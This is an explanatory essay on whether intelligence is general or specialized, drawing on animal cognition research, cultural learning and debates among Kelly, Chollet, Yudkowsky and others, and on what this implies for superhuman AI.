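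Scientific American reports that grey squirrels in a later experiment remembered up to 24 sites for up to two months. According to Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding*, this study had only a handful of animals, and red squirrels seemed to forget their sites within 34 days.

Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, would have been a better example. It stores thousands of caches of pine seeds and can return to them 7 to 11 months later. Captive nutcrackers have remembered their sites for at least nine months, according to *Behavioural and neural bases of orientation*. Balda and Kamil, in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, compared four related species in Arizona. The two that depend most on stored seeds in winter, nutcrackers and pinyon jays, remembered places most accurately.

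The nutcracker's memory seems to be specialized for places. *Examination of long-term visual memorization capacity in the Clark's nutcracker (Nucifraga columbiana)* (2018) describes a test in which two nutcrackers had to learn whether to respond left or right to each picture in a growing set. They could remember a little over 500 pictures, fewer than the 800 or so that pigeons can remember, although pigeons do not store food.

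So Kelly is right that some animals have remarkable specialized abilities, though he chose a poor example. He may also underestimate people. Trainee taxi drivers in London memorize around 25,000 streets, and anyone who needed to find thousands of seeds could draw a map.

### Ayumu's memory for numbers

A young chimpanzee called Ayumu is probably the best-known case of an animal beating people at a mental test. Inoue and Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007). They then showed Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine university students five numerals at a time. White squares covered the numerals after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and the player had to touch the squares in the right order. Someone guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts.

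Ayumu got about 79% right even at 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen. The students did about as well as he did at 650 milliseconds but much worse at the shorter times. Ai did worse than the average student, so the result applies to one exceptional chimpanzee, not the whole species.

Ayumu had also practised similar tasks for many sessions, while each student had a single session of 50 trials at each setting. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) found that two people became as accurate as Ayumu with practice. An online version of the task, *The Chimp Challenge*, also found that people could do better than the 2007 results suggested.

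People do much better than chimpanzees on broader measures of working memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in mind, compared with about seven for human adults. They consider chimpanzees comparable to children of four or five. The University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory* describes another experiment, which puts them closer to seven-year-olds. Since people use working memory for many kinds of problem, their advantage looks general.

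### Is there a g factor in animals?

Researchers can look for a g factor in animals as they do in people, by giving many individuals of one species a variety of tests. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, such as finding their way through water and telling smells apart. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variation, not far below the 45 to 48% found in people.

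The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no single general factor among 106 chimpanzees. Instead, one factor covered spatial tasks and another covered everything else. But in 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor. They attributed about half the variation in it to genetic differences.

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in 2017 and concluded that it was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They also warned that a g factor might not reflect an ability to reason, and suggested ways to check, such as testing whether animals with high scores are better at solving new problems in the wild.

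In replies published with their article, David Shuker, Louise Barrett and colleagues objected, as critics of the human g factor have, that differences between individuals cannot show how a mind works or how it evolved. A 2020 analysis by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues also found that the pattern is weaker in animals than the mouse study suggests. The 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests averaged only 0.19.

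### Comparing species by brain size

Researchers have to compare species directly to find out whether one is more intelligent than another, because a g factor within a species cannot show this. In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of tool use, deception, new behaviour, learning from others and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. They adjusted for how much scientists had studied each species. Species that did more of one tended to do more of the others, and species with larger brains tended to do more of all five.

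Two large experiments point the same way.

- In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 567 animals of 36 species. In one task, an animal had to reach food in a clear tube through the open end and resist grabbing at it through the side. Species with larger brains did better.
- In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave puzzle boxes containing food to 140 zoo carnivores of 39 species. Those with larger brains for their body size opened the boxes more often. Bears did well, while meerkats and mongooses failed.

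These results count against Kelly's claim that there is no common scale. But the scale is rough, and the experiments give conflicting results on whether absolute brain size or brain size relative to the body matters most. Ravens are an exception because they made no mistakes when Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave them the tube task in 2016, although a raven's brain is less than a twentieth the size of a chimpanzee's.

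### Two-year-olds and apes

If people simply have more general intelligence than other apes, they should be better at every kind of mental task. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested an alternative they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and children use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities.

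The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. They chose children too young for schooling to have had much influence. Each child or ape did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as its hiding place moved, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach something. Six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying to do.

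The table shows the percentage of correct responses. "Theory of mind" means understanding what others see and want.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
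| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, but children did about twice as well on social ones. Herrmann and her co-authors concluded that people differ from apes in more than general processes such as memory and learning speed.

Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, such as using a rattling sound to work out which cup held the reward. Chimpanzees tied with them on causality overall because of the fourth task, reaching for a reward with a stick, in which 74% of chimpanzees and only 23% of children succeeded. Each participant had one try at it. Without that task, children would lead on physical tasks by about 73% to 68%, still a far smaller gap than on the social tasks.

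Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did well on the other causality tasks and suggested another explanation. Perhaps people are especially good at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including the thoughts of others. That would be a broader ability than a talent for social life.

The children's age is a more serious problem. If Read and colleagues are right that chimpanzees' working memory is about as good as a four- or five-year-old's, two-year-olds would not yet have the general advantage over chimpanzees that adults have. The experiment is therefore good evidence that social skills develop early in humans, but weaker evidence that general ability contributes little to the difference between adult humans and chimpanzees.

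The testers were also human, which might have favoured the children. The researchers reply that the children were shyer than the apes, and that apes in earlier studies did no better on these social tasks with members of their own species.

### Monkeys, lemurs and ravens on the same tests

Researchers have since given all or part of this set of tests to ten other primate species and four kinds of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The non-human species had surprisingly similar results.

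*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the great apes overall. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs, which have much smaller brains, did worse than monkeys and apes on physical tasks but equally well on social ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that by four months of age, eight hand-raised ravens scored similarly to chimpanzees and orangutans.

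These similarities fit the idea that human social skills are unusual, since no other species comes near the children's scores, but they fit less well with a simple ranking by brain size. Schmitt and her co-authors point out that the tests were originally designed to study human skills, so they may miss what monkeys and apes do best. If a test is too hard or too strange for every animal, all the animals will get similar scores.

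### Learning from others

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks cultural learning is the main reason for humans' success. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, he argues that people survive by using knowledge that groups build up over many generations and that nobody could work out alone in a lifetime.

One of his examples is the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia. In 1861 they ran short of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived partly on a fern called nardoo. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but they didn't know the full method for preparing nardoo. They learned to make flour from it but left out some of the steps that make it safe to eat. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Burke and Wills wasted away and died even though they were eating plenty of it. Their companion John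 King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Copying every step, including those that seem pointless, helps people learn such a recipe. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included some useless prodding with a stick. When the box was clear, so they could see that the prodding did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left it out and the children mostly copied it. The chimpanzees' approach was more efficient, but someone who skipped seemingly pointless steps when preparing nardoo would get ill.

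On Henrich's account, people have broad abilities because of a fairly specialized talent for copying others. They can learn an almost unlimited range of things this way, because the people they copy might know about ferns, boats or algebra. Human intelligence could therefore be partly modular without being narrow.

Learning from others may also have made apes better at solving problems alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Among zoo animals kept in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The researchers think that when animals have more chances to learn from each other, selection improves the mental processes they use to learn, whether from others or by themselves. If so, general ability and social learning evolved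 together and need not be rival explanations of human intelligence.

### Brains and civilization

In 2017, Chollet went further than Henrich, writing that human intelligence is mostly in our civilization and not in our brains. He considered an individual human "pretty much useless on its own" and thought a scientist's contribution to a discovery might matter little more than one transistor on a chip. Crivello quotes and responds to these passages in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

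Crivello replies that individuals move civilization forward. One of his examples is Einstein, who worked in a patent office when he discovered special relativity, while many professors had more time and better libraries. Crivello also cites Newton, but this example supports Chollet just as much. Leibniz invented calculus independently at around the same time, so the state of knowledge probably helped both men.

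A better reply is that chimpanzees do not become scientists when they have access to human civilization. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes adopted an infant chimpanzee named Viki and raised her at home like a child. After years of teaching, she could say about four words. Chimpanzees' voices are badly suited to speech, and other chimpanzees have since learned over a hundred signs, but none has learned to hold an ordinary conversation. Most human achievements may require civilization, but they also require a brain that can absorb it.

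Chollet also cited feral children, saying that children who grow up in the wild effectively become animals and can never learn language afterwards. These cases are very weak evidence.

- Victor of Aveyron came out of the woods in southern France in about 1800, when he was around 12. He never learned to speak properly, but the physician Philippe Pinel thought he had an intellectual disability from birth. If so, that may have been why his parents abandoned him.
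- Kamala and Amala were two girls in India whom a missionary said he had rescued from wolves in 1920. The story depends mainly on his own account, and the surgeon Serge Aroles later concluded that it was a hoax.
- Genie spent most of her childhood shut in a room in Los Angeles, until she was 13. She later learned many words but little grammar. She had also suffered years of abuse and malnutrition, so her difficulties may not have been due to isolation alone.

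An experiment with children in Romanian orphanages provides much better evidence. Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned half of 136 young children to foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others. Children who had always lived with their own families averaged 109. Early care matters a great deal, but even the children who had the least of it were much more intelligent than other animals.

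In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that children need human company but disputes what Chollet infers from it. The visual cortex does not develop properly without light, but the light does not contain the instructions for building it. Almost every child in human history has grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. Human company may trigger the development of intelligence even if much of the design is in the genes.

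### The octopus and the Moon

In a thought experiment in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet predicts that a human baby's brain transplanted into an octopus "would quickly die off."

But a human baby left alone would soon die in its own body too. Octopuses hatch ready to hunt, while human infants need years of care, so survival on the sea floor is a poor test of how well a brain can adapt. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can carry out many movements with little direction from the brain, so the transplanted human brain might have less to learn than Chollet supposed.

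In 2024, Dani Clode, Tamar Makin and colleagues reported on 596 visitors to a science exhibition who tried a robotic third thumb, which they wore on one hand and moved by pressing with their toes. Within a minute, 98% of them could use it to move objects. Learning to control one extra thumb is much easier than learning to control eight arms, but the result suggests that people's control of movement is not limited to the body they were born with.

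Yudkowsky's main reply was that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. Astronauts there had to move in a sixth of Earth's gravity, and they soon found that loping or hopping worked better than walking normally. He thinks people could adapt because the Moon and Earth have enough in common, including the same laws of physics, for past experience to still be useful.

Chollet could answer that the astronauts survived only because of spacesuits and a programme that employed around 400,000 people at its height. That is true, so the Moon landings are not evidence of what one brain can do by itself. But natural selection did not prepare the astronauts or the engineers for a place without air. Octopuses could not have pooled their knowledge as the people in the programme did. They mostly live alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young cannot learn from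 her.

People with tools of stone, bone and wood lived in the Arctic, the Kalahari and the rainforests of New Guinea, while wild chimpanzees live only in the forests and savannas of equatorial Africa. The first people in the Arctic had bodies suited to the tropics and had to invent or learn ways to make warm clothing and hunt seals. A nutcracker, a bird that stores seeds, may remember more hiding places than a person could, but it cannot learn to make clothing. In that sense humans are more general than any other known animal, even if no single scale ranks all the others.

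## What human specialization would imply for artificial intelligence

A bird such as the nutcracker can remember hiding places better than a person but still be unable to do most of what people do. Kelly expects machines to surpass people in the same way, at particular tasks. He and Chollet, in Chollet's 2017 writing, treated human specialization as a reason to doubt that any machine would surpass people broadly. But someone could agree that people are specialized without sharing that doubt.

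### From human limits to machine limits

If the claim means only that human intelligence is not universal, almost nothing follows about machines, because no computer is universal either.

If the human mind is modular, intelligence may not be a single quantity that engineers could increase. They could still improve separate abilities and add speed, memory and training data, which help with many tasks. But Kelly would deny that the result could be "smarter than humans". Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to him in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten argued that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's counter-claims were true, since it "only needs to outperform us."

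Felten's example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these separate skills, and is therefore a better centre fielder. In the same way, a machine that beat a person at every mental skill would be smarter than that person, no matter how many skills there were or how we weighted them. Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more skills.

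A reader of the post objected that we know which skills a centre fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. Without a list, it would be hard to tell when a machine had surpassed people at everything. This matters less in practice, because an employer or an army can compare machines with people at the tasks it cares about.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between realists, who think intelligence is one capacity measurable in any system, and pluralists, who think it is many capacities with no common measure. According to the paper, realists see superintelligence as the main risk from AI, while pluralists expect a variety of threats that need different solutions. Felten's argument suggests that pluralists should take superintelligence seriously too, because a machine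 could outdo people in many separate capacities at once.

If humans are good at only a narrow range of tasks, superhuman machines become more likely, because people would be easy to beat at everything else. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander writes that the worst human chess players may play almost as badly as possible. He also notes that a brain can do the complicated processing needed to catch a ball within milliseconds, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. If the brain has great computing power but cannot apply it to arithmetic, a machine that can apply its power to any task could far outperform people.

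Human narrowness could still limit machines indirectly, because language models learn mostly from what people have written and might inherit their blind spots. But AI does not have to learn by imitation. Goldfeder and colleagues, who think human intelligence is very narrow, point out that AI can surpass human performance through self-play, evolutionary search or exploration in simulations. Chess engines have already done so. These methods work best when a program can easily check whether it has succeeded, so machines might escape human limits in mathematics long before they do in fields like politics.

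### Can a generalist outperform specialists?

Kelly's strongest argument against broad superiority is his engineering principle: "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions." This is reasonable if the generalist and the specialists use the same technology and have the same resources, but false otherwise. A smartphone, for example, calculates faster than a 1970s pocket calculator and takes sharper pictures than the first digital cameras.

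Even where the principle holds, it compares generalists with the best specialists, not with people. The table gives hypothetical scores out of 100 for four tasks.

| Task | Skilled human | General machine | Specialized machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing illness | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Translating contracts | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Designing bridges | 65 | 75 | 95 |
| Forecasting weather | 40 | 80 | 95 |

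On every task, the general machine scores lower than a specialist, as Kelly says it must, but higher than the skilled human. Its overall lead over the human ranges from 10 to 40 points, depending on how much each task counts.

The four specialized machines would beat the human by even more. Kelly accepts that machines as a class outdo people physically, but he is reassured that no single machine does. Yet tractors, lorries and cars replaced horses in most of their work, even though no single machine ever matched a horse at everything it can do. If a collection of specialized AI systems could do all the jobs people do, it would hardly matter to those people whether the collection counted as one mind.

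A collection of specialized systems would need a way to send each problem to the right one. Fodor raised this difficulty for minds made entirely of modules. It is less serious for machines because the part that sends the problems can be general-purpose and only has to recognize the kind of problem. A language model that calls a chess engine for chess and a calculator for arithmetic already works this way.

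The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed Kelly's principle further. He compares mental abilities to sliders, mostly linked so that raising one lowers another. Improving attention, for example, might make memory worse. He cites savants, who are brilliant at one thing and impaired in others. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* responds to Kelly and Hoel by pointing out that human abilities tend to rise and fall together, the opposite of what Hoel's sliders would produce.

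Positive correlations between abilities across people can still hide a trade-off within each person. Families with expensive houses also tend to have expensive cars because they have more money, although no family can spend the same money on both. Similarly, some brains may have more of whatever mental abilities depend on, and each brain may still have to divide up what it has. Hoel could be right about trade-offs within a brain of fixed size. But the example also shows why such trade-offs are not a general barrier, since a family with more money can spend more on both.

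The essay's main argument is that machines can have far more resources than brains. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, get rid of its heat and run on the energy in an animal's food. Its neurons could not be much smaller before random misfiring became a problem. Evolution also shaped it for finding mates and getting along in a group, which sometimes works against accurate reasoning. A computer has different limits, and engineers can devote its resources to the abilities they want. They can also give a machine several methods that would interfere with each other and let it switch between them.

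### Does learning many tasks help or hurt?

Goldfeder and colleagues support a version of Kelly's principle with evidence from ecology and machine learning. A species that can live in many environments is rarely the best adapted to any one of them. Similarly, a neural network trained on several tasks can do worse on one of them than a network trained on that task alone, which researchers call negative transfer. Training makes small changes to the strengths of a network's connections, and if one task requires a connection to get stronger while another requires it to get weaker, the changes partly cancel out. A network may also be too small to learn all the tasks well.

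Goldfeder and colleagues' best example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system whose structure and training were designed for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict these shapes as well as a specialized one, and they conclude that one AI should not do both jobs.

Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception for a generalist that specializes internally. Many large language models do something like this. Their networks contain groups of connections called experts, and a small component routes each piece of text to only a few of them. The researchers see this design as an acknowledgement that specialization is necessary.

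Expert routing shows that a large model can save computation by using only part of itself at a time. But the result is still one system that handles a wide range of tasks, so making an exception for it concedes most of the argument against generalists. The experts also don't have to resemble human specialists. When the French company Mistral examined the experts in its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious pattern in which experts handled which subjects. A generalist can also use AlphaFold as a tool, as biologists do, without needing to match it.

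Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. The history of language models suggests that a great many tasks do. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialized programs on one language task after another.

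The Open X-Embodiment project tested the same idea with robots in 2023. Google DeepMind and more than 30 other laboratories pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. For robots with little data of their own, a model trained on the whole pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods the laboratories had developed for each robot. For robots with plenty of data, the same model had no advantage over one trained on that robot alone, but a much larger model, with 55 billion parameters instead of 35 million, did benefit from the pool. Some negative transfer may therefore disappear as models grow.

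More recent results also favour generalists. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. A year later, a version of the company's general-purpose model Gemini scored 35 on that year's problems, enough for gold. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini was newer and had some extra training in mathematics. When Google released Gemini 3 later in 2025, it reported that this one model led on 19 varied tests.

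None of this refutes the narrower claim that a specialist would outperform a general model at its task if both had the same computing power, data and methods. In practice, these are seldom equal. Companies can spread the cost of a general model over millions of customers, so they can afford to spend far more on it than anyone would on a program for one task. Kelly's trade-off may be real and still be too small to offset the difference in resources.

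### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, because they think nobody could finish testing skills one by one. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

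They avoid calling SAI general because it would not extend to every computable task. They do not expect an SAI to have mastered all human tasks at the same time, and they prefer a variety of designs to a single dominant one. They expect the best results from systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world works, which the systems could use for planning.

The goal still includes most of what people mean by superintelligence. The main difference is that SAI would have to learn each task first, and it is supposed to learn fast. If it needed a day to learn an occupation, a single copy could learn 1,000 occupations in less than three years, and 1,000 copies could learn them all in a day by taking one each. Each copy might be a specialist, but together they could replace people in all 1,000 occupations.

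The definition also covers AI research, since humans can do it, so an SAI might start an intelligence explosion. Slow experiments or diminishing returns might still prevent one, but human specialization would not.

LeCun's proposal of SAI is consistent with his dismissal of takeover fears, because he bases that dismissal on the goals machines will have, not on their abilities. Anyone who disagrees with him about those goals will find SAI no more reassuring than AGI.

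### A common factor in AI test scores

Researchers have looked for a g factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as intelligence tests. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming and science.

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put that share at 75% for 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) at almost 70%. Epoch AI used a wider range of recent benchmarks and found that the largest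 component accounted for about half the variation.

Part of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2020 at nearly everything, even if its makers had to improve each skill separately. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. When he removed the steady improvement over time, the figure fell to 77%. On a set of four benchmarks, the component's share peaked at 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% for the newest group. He links the fall to the arrival of models specialized for step-by-step reasoning, but the newest group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

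Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in such studies probably reflects model size. When he included size in his analysis, the dominant factor disappeared and more specific abilities were easier to identify.

These are facts about differences between models, and a general factor in AI is ambiguous in the same way as the one in people. According to Epoch AI, one underlying ability might improve performance on every task, or the tasks might need unrelated abilities that companies develop at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce similar scores. The second-largest component in Epoch AI's data is some evidence for unrelated abilities. It separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from several OpenAI models.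 Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and the benefits had apparently not spread to everything else.

The factor weakens Kelly's picture of AI as a growing variety of minds that each excel at something different, because models have mostly been improving on many tests together, whatever the reason. But it does not show that any model has a general-purpose mechanism or a range as wide as a person's.

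### Strange intelligence

AI systems still make mistakes that few people would make. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that these mistakes don't prove the systems lack general intelligence, though critics often cite them as proof. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI mixes superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns, sometimes within a single subject.

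One definition of general intelligence is the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. By this definition, general intelligence comes in degrees, and a system can have a great deal of it despite surprising gaps. Humans have gaps too, yet nobody concludes from the Müller-Lyer illusion that people lack general intelligence.

Researchers can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for something completely different by changing a picture in ways too small for people to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such programs respond consistently to real features of images that people cannot see. The errors came from this different way of recognizing objects, which worked well on ordinary pictures, and not from a failure to learn what the objects looked like, as many critics had thought.

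Chilson and Schwitzgebel also caution AI's admirers that a machine could get a high IQ score without having the many other abilities that may go with such a score in people. They think there is no objective way to combine a system's strengths and weaknesses into one number, because equally plausible formulas would give very different results.

For similar reasons, they doubt that machines will surpass people in virtually everything. They expect people to remain better at some things as long as machines and brains work differently. This is a sensible guess, but a difference in design does not guarantee it. Chess engines work very differently from human players, yet people are not stronger overall in any part of the game. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, observed in 2026 that people's remaining advantages at mental tasks tend to disappear almost as soon as somebody identifies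 them.

Even if some human advantages last, their importance depends on what they are. People might always be better at choosing a restaurant for a friend, but that would offer little protection if machines were better at science, engineering, persuasion and war. Strange intelligence is therefore compatible with most hopes and fears about superintelligence. It is mainly a reason to test AI systems on a wide range of tasks, because an AI's success or failure at one task is weaker evidence about how it will do at the next than a person's would be.

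### Chollet's upper bound

In March 2026, Chollet gave a new reason to doubt that machines will become far more intelligent than people. In posts quoted by Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." The ratio is between a system's experience and the skill it gains from it, much as in his 2019 definition. He compares increasing this ratio to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because a ball that is already nearly round can improve only a little.

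Chollet thinks smart people are close enough to the limit that further gains would be small. He accepts that machines will have other advantages, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he says people can get most of these from external tools.

In 2017 he denied that general intelligence existed, but he now treats intelligence as general enough to have a maximum and places people near it. The new argument also conflicts with the view that human ability is narrow, since a learner close to the maximum over a wide scope would not be narrow. Kelly had raised the same possibility in The Technium, asking "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

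Some tasks clearly do have such a limit. No amount of intelligence will help anyone predict the toss of a fair coin. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that events such as elections are also partly random, and that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone could. They expect that AI can far surpass people, as it has in chess, in relatively few mental tasks. But this limit depends on how predictable the world is, so researchers have to establish it task by task. Nobody has measured how close people are to the best possible learner in general.

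In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell objects that tools do not make up for a small working memory. Someone can write 500 facts in a notebook and look up any of them, but can still think about only a few at once, so they may miss a pattern that depends on hundreds of them. His example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts can affect each other. Scientists with computers and notebooks worked on predicting protein shapes for decades before AlphaFold did it accurately.

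Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool people built. But if tools include AI systems that find patterns no person could find, the claim that people with tools can keep up with AI is no longer very informative about human intelligence.

A system can become much more powerful even when its efficiency can barely improve. The best electric motors turn about 95% of the energy they receive into motion, so none could ever be twice as efficient, but engineers can build one motor a million times as powerful as another with the same efficiency. Similarly, a machine that learned no more from each experience than a clever person does, but worked a thousand times as fast and ran as a million copies, could achieve far more than any person.
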